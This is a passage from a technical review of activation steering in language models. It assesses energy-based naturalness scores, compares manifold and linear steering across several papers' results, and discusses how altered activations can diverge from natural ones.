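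### When the order is enough

The main defence of E_BC is that it may not need to be a negative log-density for its purpose. Wurgaft and colleagues use it to rank two kinds of path on the same task, with the same prompts and curve. As LeCun and colleagues argued, a ranking needs only the right order, so any score that rises whenever the true density falls would work. Järve and colleagues make the same point about detection, since the chance that a familiar input scores better than an unfamiliar one depends only on the order of the scores.

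This is right for a single output, but E_BC adds up fifty of them. Suppose one path has all fifty waypoints at a distance of 0.02 nats, for a total of 1.00, and another has 48 waypoints at 0.001 and two at 0.40, for a total of 0.85. E_BC ranks the second path as more natural. If the true energy grew with the square of the distance, the totals would be 0.02 and 0.32, and the first path would rank as more natural, even though squaring doesn't change the order of individual waypoints.

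This particular reversal is unlikely to help linear steering. Wurgaft and colleagues report that its worst outputs come near the middle of the path, where unrelated tokens are sometimes more probable than any single answer. A steeper energy would penalise those waypoints even more. The ranking is more vulnerable to errors that favour one method throughout, such as a bias towards average outputs. It is reasonable to accept E_BC as evidence that one path stays closer to the curve, but to doubt any claim about how improbable the outputs are.

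### The missing control

Measuring the distances for unsteered outputs would be the simplest way to find out what they mean, but Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this. The outputs have to come from questions not used to fit the curve, because the curve passes through averages, and each average is shifted towards the outputs it includes. This bias would be severe for letters, where each average covers only two questions.

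An experimenter could leave out one weekday question at a time, refit the curve to the other 48 and measure how far the omitted output lies from it, which would give 49 distances for unsteered outputs. New wordings of the questions would give a better sample, and Oozeer and colleagues have already written 1,029 weekday prompts for another purpose. The experimenter could then report what share of steered waypoints lie farther from the curve than, say, 95% of the unsteered outputs. A low share wouldn't show that steering had worked, since an output that never moved would also lie close to the curve.

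How to interpret the weekday results depends heavily on this missing number. If the model's own held-out outputs averaged 0.03 nats from the curve, outputs from both steering methods would be closer to it on average. If they averaged 0.007 nats, only manifold steering would match ordinary outputs. If they averaged 0.0005 nats, both methods would be far outside the normal range, linear steering more so.

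The control would also give an estimate of k. Near the curve, the density overlap^k is a bell curve in each of the six directions perpendicular to it, and each direction adds 1/(2k) to the average distance, for a total of 3/k. If held-out outputs averaged 0.03 nats from the curve, k would be 100, and the difference between linear and manifold steering, 0.012 nats per waypoint, would correspond to 1.2 nats of log-density. The density at a typical output would then be about three times as high under manifold steering as under linear steering. If held-out outputs averaged 0.003 nats, k would be 1,000, the difference would be 12 nats, and the density would be about 160,000 times as high. The published energies are compatible with both values of k, and both estimates assume that outputs scatter equally in all six directions.

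### Other ways to estimate naturalness

An experimenter with more unsteered outputs could work without the curve. The main alternatives make different assumptions about regions where no output has appeared.

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the curve | All points on the curve are equally natural | Needs an order for the answers and says nothing about frequency |
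| Nearest neighbours | The sample covers the range of natural outputs | Needs many prompts, and rare natural outputs look unnatural |
| Kernel density | One amount of smoothing suits the whole space | Sensitive to the amount of smoothing, and poor in many dimensions |
| Mahalanobis distance | Each answer has one bell-shaped cluster | Needs enough outputs to estimate the shape of each cluster |
| Trained energy-based model | The network gives sensible energies away from the examples | Needs training and sampling, and may have false low-energy regions |

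The nearest-neighbour method scores an output by its distance to, say, the fifth-closest unsteered output. If that distance is r, the estimated density in seven dimensions is proportional to 1/r⁷, so the negative log-density is 7 log r plus a constant. Doubling the distance adds 4.9 nats to the negative log-density. For ages, which have 91 dimensions, it would add 63 nats, so small errors in distance would become enormous errors in density. For ages, it is safer to use the distance itself and compare it with the same distance for held-out outputs.

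Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every unsteered output and adds the bumps up. Narrow bumps leave almost no density between the examples, and wide ones blur the seven clusters together. Bethune and colleagues used a related kernel method as a baseline when they compared ways to find paths between images. It needed the entire dataset for every calculation and depended strongly on the width of the bumps. Another baseline used a limited number of bumps, which took less computation but could miss fine structure. Both rely on straight-line distances, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

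The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an output lies from a cluster's centre relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. Unlike d_BC, it would distinguish outputs that put some probability on neighbouring days from outputs that put it on "other". But the weekday task has only seven outputs per answer, and seven points vary in at most six directions, too few to describe a cluster in seven dimensions. Pooling the spread of all the clusters would help, but only after shifting each day to a common position, because outputs for Monday put some probability on Tuesday, while those for Thursday put some on Friday. An output halfway between two clusters would also score as unnatural, although it scores as perfect when measured against the curve.

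A trained energy-based model makes the fewest assumptions about shape, and Bethune and colleagues found that theirs worked better in high dimensions than the kernel methods. It was also the hardest to train. For natural images, they used a compressed representation because sampling directly in pixel space is difficult. Such a model is more complex than necessary for eight probabilities, though it might suit ages or the full vocabulary.

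On the weekdays task, nearest neighbours and a few hundred held-out prompts would be enough to test whether steered outputs resemble unsteered ones. Testing each steering method already takes 33,600 runs, so running all 1,029 existing prompts without steering would add only about 3% more computation for one method.

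## What have steering experiments found, and does low energy mean success?

Wurgaft and colleagues report lower energies for manifold steering than for linear steering on weekdays, months, letters and ages. Each energy is a sum over fifty waypoints, so dividing it by fifty gives the average distance in nats from the behaviour curve.

| Task | Energy, manifold | Energy, linear | Ratio | Per waypoint, manifold | Per waypoint, linear |
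|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 2.7 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| Months | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Letters | 2.42 ± 0.07 | 6.95 ± 0.27 | 2.9 | 0.048 | 0.139 |
| Ages | 5.21 ± 0.09 | 13.49 ± 0.29 | 2.6 | 0.104 | 0.270 |

The errors are standard errors over pairs of answers. Averaged over the four tasks, linear steering has 2.8 times the energy of manifold steering, and the difference is statistically significant in each task (p < 0.001). This factor depends on the choice of distance. For similar distributions, the Bhattacharyya distance is close to the square of the Hellinger distance, so linear steering deviates about 1.7 times as far when measured by Hellinger distance.

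The ratio between the two methods' energies is similar in every task, but the energies vary. On ages, manifold steering's outputs are on average 0.104 nats from the curve, more than five times as far as linear steering's outputs on weekdays. Without distances for held-out unsteered outputs, it is unclear whether 0.1 nats is typical for a task with 91 answers. The energies can therefore rank two methods on the same task, but they don't show that manifold steering is less natural for ages than linear steering is for weekdays.

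Each average also mixes easy pairs of days with hard ones. On an evenly spaced ring, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days lies 0.90 radii from the centre, so the line stays close to the ring. The midpoint is at 0.62 radii for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. Linear steering should therefore do little harm between neighbours and much more between distant days. The standard errors are consistent with this, since 0.11 over 42 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 for linear steering, compared with 0.2 for manifold steering.

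The standard errors for the weekday task are probably too small, because the 42 pairs include each pair of days in both directions. Steering from Thursday to Monday uses the same 16 prompts and passes through the same activations as steering from Monday to Thursday, in reverse order, so the two energies should be equal. That leaves 21 separate measurements and makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large. The gap of 0.59 between the two methods is still large compared with the corrected errors. A more serious limitation is that all four results come from one layer of one model, with one wording per task.

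### Jumps along the path

Plots of the output probabilities, not the energies, provide the evidence that manifold steering moves through the answers in order while linear steering jumps from the first to the last. These plots average over 16 prompts, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a gradual shift. If each prompt switched from Monday to Thursday at a different waypoint, the average would show Monday's probability falling gradually as Thursday's rose, even though no single output was a mixture of the two.

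Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast in two tasks where the model learns an arrangement of nouns from its prompt. One uses the five-by-five grid, and the other uses a nine-by-nine grid with two opposite edges joined to make a cylinder. After reading a walk of 2,048 nouns on the cylinder, the model puts more than 80% of its probability on valid next steps. Moving the activation along one axis of the fitted surface shifts the predictions along that axis and hardly changes their position on the other. Linear steering makes the predictions jump from the starting noun to the target. These results come from five prompts per task, and no energies have been published for them.

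### Matching distances on the two manifolds

Before steering the model, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether the activation manifold and the behaviour manifold have similar shapes. For many pairs of points, they measured the distance along each manifold and calculated the correlation between the two distances. They then repeated the calculation using straight-line distances between activations instead of distances along the activation manifold. The table includes Mountain Car, their experiment with a network that predicts video frames.

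| Task | Distance along the activation manifold | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Mountain Car | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so distances along both grow with the number of answers in between. If the 91 ages were evenly spaced on one curve and the gaps on the other alternated between 1 and 3 units, distances along the two curves would still have a correlation above 0.999. The result for ages therefore shows little more than that both curves put the ages in the same order.

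The straight-line comparison has a different problem. Two outputs that share no possible answer are at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1, whether their ages differ by ten years or fifty. Straight-line distances between outputs would therefore also correlate poorly with distances along the behaviour curve. Comparing straight-line distances in activation space with straight-line distances in behaviour space would be fairer.

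In the grid and cylinder tasks, the experimenters supply part of the structure. Two adjacent nouns on the grid have no neighbours in common, so the model's predictions after one should differ almost completely from its predictions after the other. Two nouns that touch only at a corner share two neighbours, so they may look closer than adjacent nouns when judged by outputs alone. The grid appears in the behaviour distances at least partly because Wurgaft and colleagues give each noun its grid coordinates, fit a surface to them and measure along that surface.

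In Mountain Car, a standard control problem, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to escape from a valley. The network's activations for the wall at one end of the track are a short straight-line distance from those for the goal at the other end, even though the car would have to travel almost the whole track between them. This helps to explain the correlation of 0.06.

The correlation of 0.99 is partly a result of the method, because the experimenters calculated the network's "behaviour" from distances between its activations. The frames are better evidence because the network generates them. When the experimenters steered the car's position from −0.4 to 0.4 along the curve, the car in the frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight line, it became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to the end.

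### Is it the shape of the path?

The shape of the path may not fully explain the 2.8-fold difference, because linear steering replaced the whole activation while manifold steering replaced only 64 components of it. When Oozeer and colleagues (May 2026) restricted both methods to 64 components on the same four tasks, manifold steering's advantage disappeared. Their table also includes a third method, which learns its path from the model's outputs and replaces the whole activation.

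| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve through averages | Energy, learned path | Final target probability, straight line or curve | Final target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.0456 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

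This doesn't settle whether the path's shape matters, because neither the straight line nor the curve steered the model properly. On weekdays, both paths end at the target day's average activation within the 64 components, but the model gave the target day a probability of only 4.9% there. A weekday was the most probable token at no more than 5% of the waypoints.

The cause may be how the activation was replaced. The code that Oozeer and colleagues give for this step doesn't subtract the average activation before applying the PCA components. If their waypoints do include that subtraction, the mismatch would shift every injected activation on both the straight line and the curve.

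The choice of prompts could also explain this. With 21 wordings of each question instead of one, some of the 64 components presumably describe the wording. The part of the activation that stays unchanged could then carry more of the prompt's original answer.

Oozeer and colleagues' result for the weekday curve also differs greatly from the original result of Wurgaft and colleagues. If the energies Oozeer and colleagues report are averages over waypoints, their curve lies 0.101 nats from natural outputs, compared with 0.007 in the original. They describe their model as the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which may answer the questions in a different style.

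They don't state whether their energies are sums or averages, but the target probabilities make averages more likely. On months, the last output gives the target 46.7% under the learned path and 12.8% under linear steering, so the two outputs are at least 0.077 nats apart, however the remaining probability is distributed. If the output with 46.7% is close to an ordinary answer, as the learned path's low energy on months suggests, then the last waypoint of linear steering lies about 0.08 nats from natural outputs. The first waypoint, which is also the average activation for a month, should lie about as far away. Together they would add about 0.15 to a sum, more than the 0.112 reported for all fifty waypoints.

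Even with the scale settled, neither paper's energies are consistently higher. For linear steering, the later paper's energy per waypoint is about five times the earlier paper's on weekdays, but about a fifth of it on letters.

### A path learned from the model's outputs

The third method of Oozeer and colleagues learns the geometry without using average activations. They train a small network, called an encoder, to turn each activation into a short list of numbers (seven for weekdays), so that the distance between two lists matches the Hellinger distance between the outputs the activations produce. A change to the activation that doesn't affect the output should then have almost no length. An optimiser starts with a straight line between two average activations and moves the points in between until the path is as short as possible by this measure.

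The encoder needs a list of possible answers, but it doesn't need prompts labeled with the correct answer or to be told that weekdays form a loop. The learned path has about a twelfth of the energy of either the straight line or the curve on weekdays, and less than half on months. On letters and ages, it has more energy than both.

The learned path also gives the target a higher probability in every task, because it replaces the whole activation at the end of the path, while the other two methods replace only 64 components. The shape of the path has no effect on this result, since all three methods end at the target's average activation and the target probability is measured there. A straight line that replaced the whole activation would end at the same point, with the same target probability. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the learned path's advantage is "partly an architectural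 choice", but its advantage in target probability is entirely due to that choice.

The energy comparison has a similar confound. In the original experiment the straight line replaced the whole activation, whereas here the learned path does. Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders on the 64 components alone, and on weekdays all fifteen scored within 0.0002 of the straight line. Replacing the whole activation may therefore account for much of the improvement. They note that the missing control is to run both the straight line and the curve with the whole activation replaced. Neither paper reports the curve under that condition, so the effect of the path's shape on energy remains uncertain.

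### When nothing happens

Oozeer and colleagues attribute the higher energies on letters and ages to the other methods mostly failing to steer, which left their outputs close to where they started. Low energy alone doesn't show that steering worked. If an intervention has no effect, the model gives its ordinary answer at every waypoint, so the energy is as low as it is for unsteered outputs.

In the toy week example, suppose an experimenter asks a question whose answer is Friday and tries to steer the model from Monday to Thursday. The distance travelled is the sum of the Hellinger distances between successive outputs along the path.

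| What the outputs do | Average energy | Final probability of Thursday | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the ordinary Friday answer | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Switch from Monday to Thursday between two waypoints | 0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Crossfade from Monday to Thursday | 0.15 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Pass through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve | 0 | 90% | about 2.4 |

Three of the four cases have zero energy. The target probability identifies the case where nothing happened, and the distance travelled distinguishes the sudden switch from the orderly transition. But a longer distance isn't always better, because outputs that move back and forth also cover a long distance. It helps to count how many intermediate answers become the most probable at some point.

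Oozeer and colleagues measured all of these, and their results contradict their explanation for the curve through the averages. The curve had less energy than the learned path even though its outputs travelled much farther (0.63 compared with 0.25 on letters, and 8.1 compared with 1.1 on ages). The explanation better fits linear steering on ages, where the outputs travelled only 0.54.

They interpret the distance of 8.1 as overshooting because it exceeds 1, the largest possible Hellinger distance between two outputs. But a path can be much longer than the distance between its ends. The orderly passage in the toy week covers 2.4 in three steps, and two ages can be dozens of steps apart. In addition, 95% of the expected in-between ages became the most probable answer at some waypoint on the curve. This looks more like the orderly progression that Wurgaft and colleagues describe than like overshooting.

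The learned path visits only 14% of the ages in between. Its distance of 1.1 is almost exactly the length of the shortest path through behaviour space between two outputs that share no answer, (π/2)/√2 ≈ 1.11, so it seems to go almost directly from one age to the other. On months, it has the lowest energy of the three methods but visits only half of the months in between, while the curve visits 82%. As in the toy example, a path can have low energy without an orderly progression.

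A direct crossfade can't fully explain the learned path's energy on ages. A mixture of two ordinary answers is never more than 0.35 nats from the nearer one, but the learned path averages 0.53 if the energies are averages. The excess may arise because the model's ordinary reply to these prompts often starts with a word instead of a number. An output that put 78.5% of its probability on one age would then be unusually concentrated, so it would score as unnatural.

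On ages, the curve scores 10% higher in energy than the straight line (0.208 against 0.188), but its outputs travel fifteen times as far. Ranking the two by energy alone would favour the straight line, even though it changed the outputs much less. A fairer comparison would adjust each method's strength until both gave the target the same probability before comparing energies. Wurgaft and colleagues plot output probabilities for example pairs, but they report energies without target probabilities or distances travelled.

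### Natural outputs that miss the target

Steering can also miss its target while producing an output that the model might produce without steering. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so a single next-token distribution gives its prediction for the next number. After about a hundred numbers, this prediction closely matches the distribution that generated the list.

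They then tried to move the prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. When they steered in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700, the standard deviation was much too large by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Steering along a curve through the average activations for the means in between kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. A path built from linear classifiers trained to recognise each mean also preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

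The widening is not what a simple calculation would predict. Sarfati and colleagues describe steering activations from the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication remain before the logits. If the logits changed linearly with the activation, the halfway point would average the logits for the two means:

½[−(x − 300)²/(2·100²) − (x − 700)²/(2·100²)] = −(x − 500)²/(2·100²) − 2.

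The constant disappears in the softmax, which leaves a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. Averaging the probabilities instead would give two separate peaks and a standard deviation of 224. The extra spread presumably comes from the normalisation step, or from logits that don't follow a normal distribution far from the mean.

Whether the wide prediction is unnatural depends on which predictions it is compared with. A normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200 is 0.11 nats from one with a standard deviation of 100, so it would score badly against a curve fitted only to predictions with a standard deviation of 100. But Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model lists with standard deviations up to 200, and a wide prediction is ordinary for those lists.

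The unsteered model also widens its prediction when its evidence changes. In another experiment, the mean of the numbers in the list jumped from 300 to 700. The predicted mean adapted quickly, but the spread grew and took about 300 more numbers to return to its true value. Linear steering changed something the experimenters wanted to keep, but it may have produced a kind of prediction the model also makes without steering. Energy measured against a broad set of natural outputs would not reveal the mistake.

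### Abstract traits and whole texts

In all these experiments, the answers come from a known list and have a natural order or arrangement. Wurgaft and colleagues chose such tasks because the concept appears directly in the next token, and they leave traits such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to future work. A model can refuse a request in thousands of ways, so there is no short list of answers to build a behaviour space from. If a researcher instead scored whole replies for how strongly they refuse and fitted a curve to the scores, a fluent refusal and a repetitive one might get the same score. The energy would then miss the kind of damage that strong steering causes.

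Other methods for following curves don't need E_BC, so their results are hard to compare with these. One is Curveball steering, which Raval and colleagues introduced in 2026. Oozeer and colleagues describe it as moving in a straight line through coordinates found by polynomial kernel PCA, a version of PCA that also uses products of the original coordinates. A straight line in those coordinates can be a curve in activation space. Oozeer and colleagues don't include the method in their own comparison.

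In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated whole texts, measuring both whether steering had its intended effect and whether the model could still do its task. They tested prompting and several common steering methods on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Most of the steering methods add a fixed direction to the activations, and none follows a fitted manifold. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether manifold steering would do better, but it does show that a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

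One set of experiments tests whether steering can give a reply a simple property, such as using only lowercase letters or ending with "Hope this helps!". The steered model is given only the user's question, not the requirement. A program checks for the property, and a language model judges whether the reply is coherent and answers the question. The best steering method for each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, while stating the requirement in the prompt succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. No steering method ever produced the fixed ending.

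In another test, researchers tried to shorten the model's reasoning on mathematics problems without making its answers worse. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 50.6% of the problems correctly. Steering along the direction found by a linear classifier shortened its reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell to 33.8%. A method called ITI, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, had the highest accuracy of all, at 51.8%, but made the reasoning 2.1% longer. Ranking the methods only by how well they preserved ability would therefore put ITI first, even though it failed to shorten the reasoning. An energy score has the same weakness when researchers report it without also reporting how much steering changed the behavior it targeted.

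Prompting shortened the reasoning by 29.6% and kept accuracy at 47.2%, beating the classifier direction on both measures. Its outputs also count as natural, since they come from an unsteered model. On tasks where the model uses tools over several turns, however, the best steering method did slightly better than prompting on all three models, although the highest success rate was only 10.5%. Cai and colleagues also found that better first decisions about tools didn't always lead to better results later. With Qwen3-8B, steering along a PCA direction led to a correct first decision in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But after the user supplied the missing information or tool, the steered model's success rate was 16.3%, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

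## Can natural outputs come from unnatural activations?

In Cai and colleagues' tool-use conversations, the steered Qwen3-8B may have done worse later on because steering changed its activations in ways that did not show in its first decisions. An energy calculated from next-token outputs, such as E_BC, cannot detect such changes.

Unnatural activations can produce natural outputs because an activation can change in many ways without changing the measured probabilities. In the weekday task, only seven of the eight output probabilities can vary independently. For very small changes, they respond linearly to the 4,096 numbers in an activation, so at least 4,089 independent directions leave all eight probabilities unchanged. Some of these directions only move probability between tokens in the "other" class. Others may have little effect on the first word of an answer but disturb the words that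 follow, because later token positions attend to the altered position in the remaining layers.

### An output that depends on one coordinate

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. The model's next word is "Monday" with probability 1/(1 + e^−x) and "Thursday" otherwise, and y affects only later words. On ordinary prompts, the activation is near (2, 2) when the answer is Monday and near (−2, −2) when it is Thursday.

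An experimenter takes a Thursday activation and changes x from −2 to 2, which gives (2, −2). The model answers "Monday" with a probability of 88%, the same as on an ordinary Monday question, so the output has zero energy. But the activation is 4 units from both natural clusters, and if the model then explains its answer, y may push the explanation towards Thursday.

If y affected nothing, this displacement would be harmless. Grant and colleagues define a "behavioral null-space" as the set of displacements that leave the output unchanged when added to any activation in a chosen collection. Whether a displacement is in the null-space depends on what counts as the output, so a change in y is in it if the output is the next word but not if the output is the whole reply.

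### The right answer by the wrong route

Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand to show how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. An activation of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns the activation to class A if the three outputs have a positive sum, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To steer an activation from B to A, they add the class A average minus the class B average.

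| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both steered activations have sums typical of class A, but the first gets its sum from unit 3, which is off in every natural activation. An experimenter who saw only the sums would wrongly conclude that steering had used the network's usual mechanism in both cases.

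Moving the first steered activation to the nearest point on the line segment between the two natural class A activations switches unit 3 off again. The sum drops to zero and the network returns to class B, which confirms that steering had worked only by leaving the natural region. This correction has a limit, because a point between natural activations isn't necessarily natural itself. The corrected point is exactly halfway between the two natural class A activations, yet the network assigns it to class B.

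A hidden route can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With the first steered activation, the network outputs A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without steering, it outputs C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. Tests with signals below 0.75 would therefore miss the change. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

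### Misleading subspaces

To find which part of an activation carries a piece of information, experimenters often copy one component of the activation, called a subspace, from one prompt to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, warned that this can produce an illusion. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, the illusion involves an interaction between directions that have no effect on the output and dormant directions, which do not vary across the model's inputs.

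Two coordinates, a and b, are enough to show the effect. Suppose a is 1 when the answer is Monday and −1 when it is Thursday, but has no effect on the later layers. b would affect them, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The model gets its answer from another part of the network. Copying a from a Monday prompt to a Thursday prompt therefore doesn't change the output, and neither does copying b, because it is 0 on both prompts.

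The experimenter then tries the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Copying the component along v from the Monday activation (1, 0) to the Thursday activation (−1, 0) gives

(−1, 0) + √2·v = (0, 1).

Now b is 1, and the output switches to Monday. The model never uses b to answer, but the experiment seems to show that it stores the day along the diagonal. Comparing the altered activation with natural ones would reveal the problem, because b is 0 in every natural activation.

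A direction can be misleading without being dormant. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is a − b + ½c + ½d, and a always equals b on natural inputs, so together they have no effect on any natural output. Replacing b in the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) with its value from a second activation, (3, 3, −1, −1), changes the output from 1 to −1, which is also the second activation's output. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

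Whether a successful intervention looks like an illusion depends on which inputs the experimenter has tried. Activations along a direction may stay constant over 49 weekday questions but vary on other text, where the model uses that direction. Copying activations along it would then have revealed a real mechanism, though not the one that answers weekday questions. A successful intervention is better evidence that the model can produce an answer in a certain way than that it normally does.

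### Norms and angles

The simplest checks on an altered activation compare it with the original. The norm ratio is the length of the altered vector divided by the length of the original. The cosine similarity measures the angle between them, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, used both checks on their steering of networks that plan routes. These networks build a short tour through a set of cities by choosing one city at a time. In one network, LEHD, a linear classifier could predict the city two steps ahead with about 80% accuracy from the vectors that represent the unvisited cities. To test whether LEHD uses this information, the researchers took its second choice for the next city and worked out the route it would follow from there. They then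 changed the vectors of cities further along that route, but not those of the two immediate candidates.

If r is a city's vector and W the weights of the classifier, the steered vector is

r + αW/‖W‖².

The classifier's score is W·r plus a constant, so this change raises the score by exactly α, the steering strength. At α = 5, the change moved the network's preference towards its second choice, while changes in random directions did not.

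The norm ratio R and the cosine c also determine how far the vector moved. By the law of cosines, this distance is √(R² + 1 − 2Rc) times the vector's original length.

| Steering strength | Norm ratio | Cosine | Angle | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.987 | 9° | 17% |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.896 | 26° | 52% |

The last two columns are approximate because they treat the reported figures as if they described a single vector. Their values grow roughly in proportion to the strength, as expected when the experimenter adds longer vectors in the same direction. At strength 3, the steered vector is still mostly the original, but at strength 10 the added part is half as long as the original, so the size of the change could more plausibly cause damage.

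These figures don't show whether either vector is natural. Askari and colleagues also measured the cosine between randomly chosen unvisited cities in different problems, and it averaged just under 0.4 in most of the decoder's layers. Two natural vectors are therefore usually much less alike than a vector and its steered version, even at strength 10. The steered vector could still be unnatural, because natural vectors may differ in some directions and hardly at all in others.

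Suppose the first coordinate of natural activations averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Moving (10, 0) to (10, 1.6) gives a norm ratio of 1.01 and a cosine of 0.987, close to the figures for strength 3, but it puts the second coordinate 32 standard deviations from its average. Moving (10, 0) to (13, 0) gives a norm ratio of 1.3, which looks worse, but the result is ordinary because the first coordinate is only one standard deviation from its average.

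The Monday and Thursday example is even harder for these checks. Changing (−2, −2) to (2, −2) leaves the norm unchanged and gives a cosine of 0. A natural Monday activation has a cosine of −1 with the original, so the unnatural activation scores better on cosine. Norms and angles can show that a change is large, but deciding whether the result is natural requires a sample of natural activations.

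### Distance from natural activations

With a sample of natural activations, an experimenter can measure how far a steered activation is from its nearest natural neighbour, or from a flat surface fitted through several neighbours. Grant and colleagues used both measures, along with a kernel density estimate and the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance points must move to turn one set of activations into another.

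They applied these measures to three common interventions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they added average differences to activations and replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned features. In another Llama-based model, they swapped learned subspaces between prompts. In all three cases, the earth mover's distance was greater between altered and natural activations than between two sets of natural ones. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the experiments.

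Small distances can mislead too, especially for the average activations that Wurgaft and colleagues inject. Suppose natural activations for one answer scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Each activation then lies about √4,096 = 64 units from the centre, and any two lie about 91 units apart. The centre is closer to every natural activation than they are to each other, so its distance to the nearest neighbour makes it look exceptionally natural, even though no natural activation lies near it. Real activations scatter less evenly, which weakens the effect, but the problem is the same as with the run of coin flips that never lands tails. The earth mover's distance would help because it compares whole sets, so it would detect if every steered activation were the same average.

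None of these distances shows whether a divergence matters. Grant and colleagues propose a test for that:

1. Find the steered activation's nearest neighbours among natural activations with the intended answer, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Find the part of the steered activation that sticks out from this surface.
3. Add that part to many natural activations and measure how much the output changes.
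4. Call the divergence harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

If natural Monday activations vary mainly in x, the part of the steered activation (2, −2) that falls outside this variation is (0, −4). This part passes the test if the experimenter records only the next word, but fails if they record the whole reply. The test can still miss dormant changes, because it covers only the activations and contexts the experimenter chose.

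The proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which subspace to swap. It adds a training penalty for the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty instead of the usual objective cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty also reduced divergence without making the intervention less successful.

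Subspaces learned with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes that were absent from training. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in this success. However, the runs used three training objectives, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them. Grant and colleagues also caution that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden routes. In their hand-built network, that depends on whether unit 3 switches on, and a small displacement in the right direction could switch it on.

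### Models trained on activations

Distances to neighbours depend on a limited sample. Luo and colleagues instead train a generative model, called GLP, to produce new activations that resemble natural ones. They mix a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1,

and train a network to predict ε − z₀ from the mixture and t. To generate an activation, they start from pure noise at t = 1 and use the predictions to move towards t = 0 in small steps. The network consists of layers similar to those in Llama, but without attention, because it models one token position at a time. They trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for a Llama model with one billion, and a version with 3.4 billion for a Llama model with eight billion.

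They evaluated the results with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations. Even two sets of natural activations have a distance above zero, because the samples are finite.

| Activations compared with natural ones | Smaller Llama | Larger Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Other natural activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best GLP samples | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

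GLP started from noise and still scored better than the autoencoders, which started from real activations. For the larger Llama, however, its score is closer to the autoencoder's than to that of natural activations. Luo and colleagues call the samples nearly indistinguishable from real ones, partly because the two sets overlap in a plot of their two main directions of variation. Neither the score nor the plot would reveal every difference. A ring of points and a round cloud with the same average and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero, so the measure could miss the empty centre of a circle of weekdays.

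GLP can also repair steered activations. Luo and colleagues mix the steered activation with an equal share of noise, then use GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. This should restore natural details while preserving the intended change. The procedure does little damage to natural activations, raising the larger Llama's prediction loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder.

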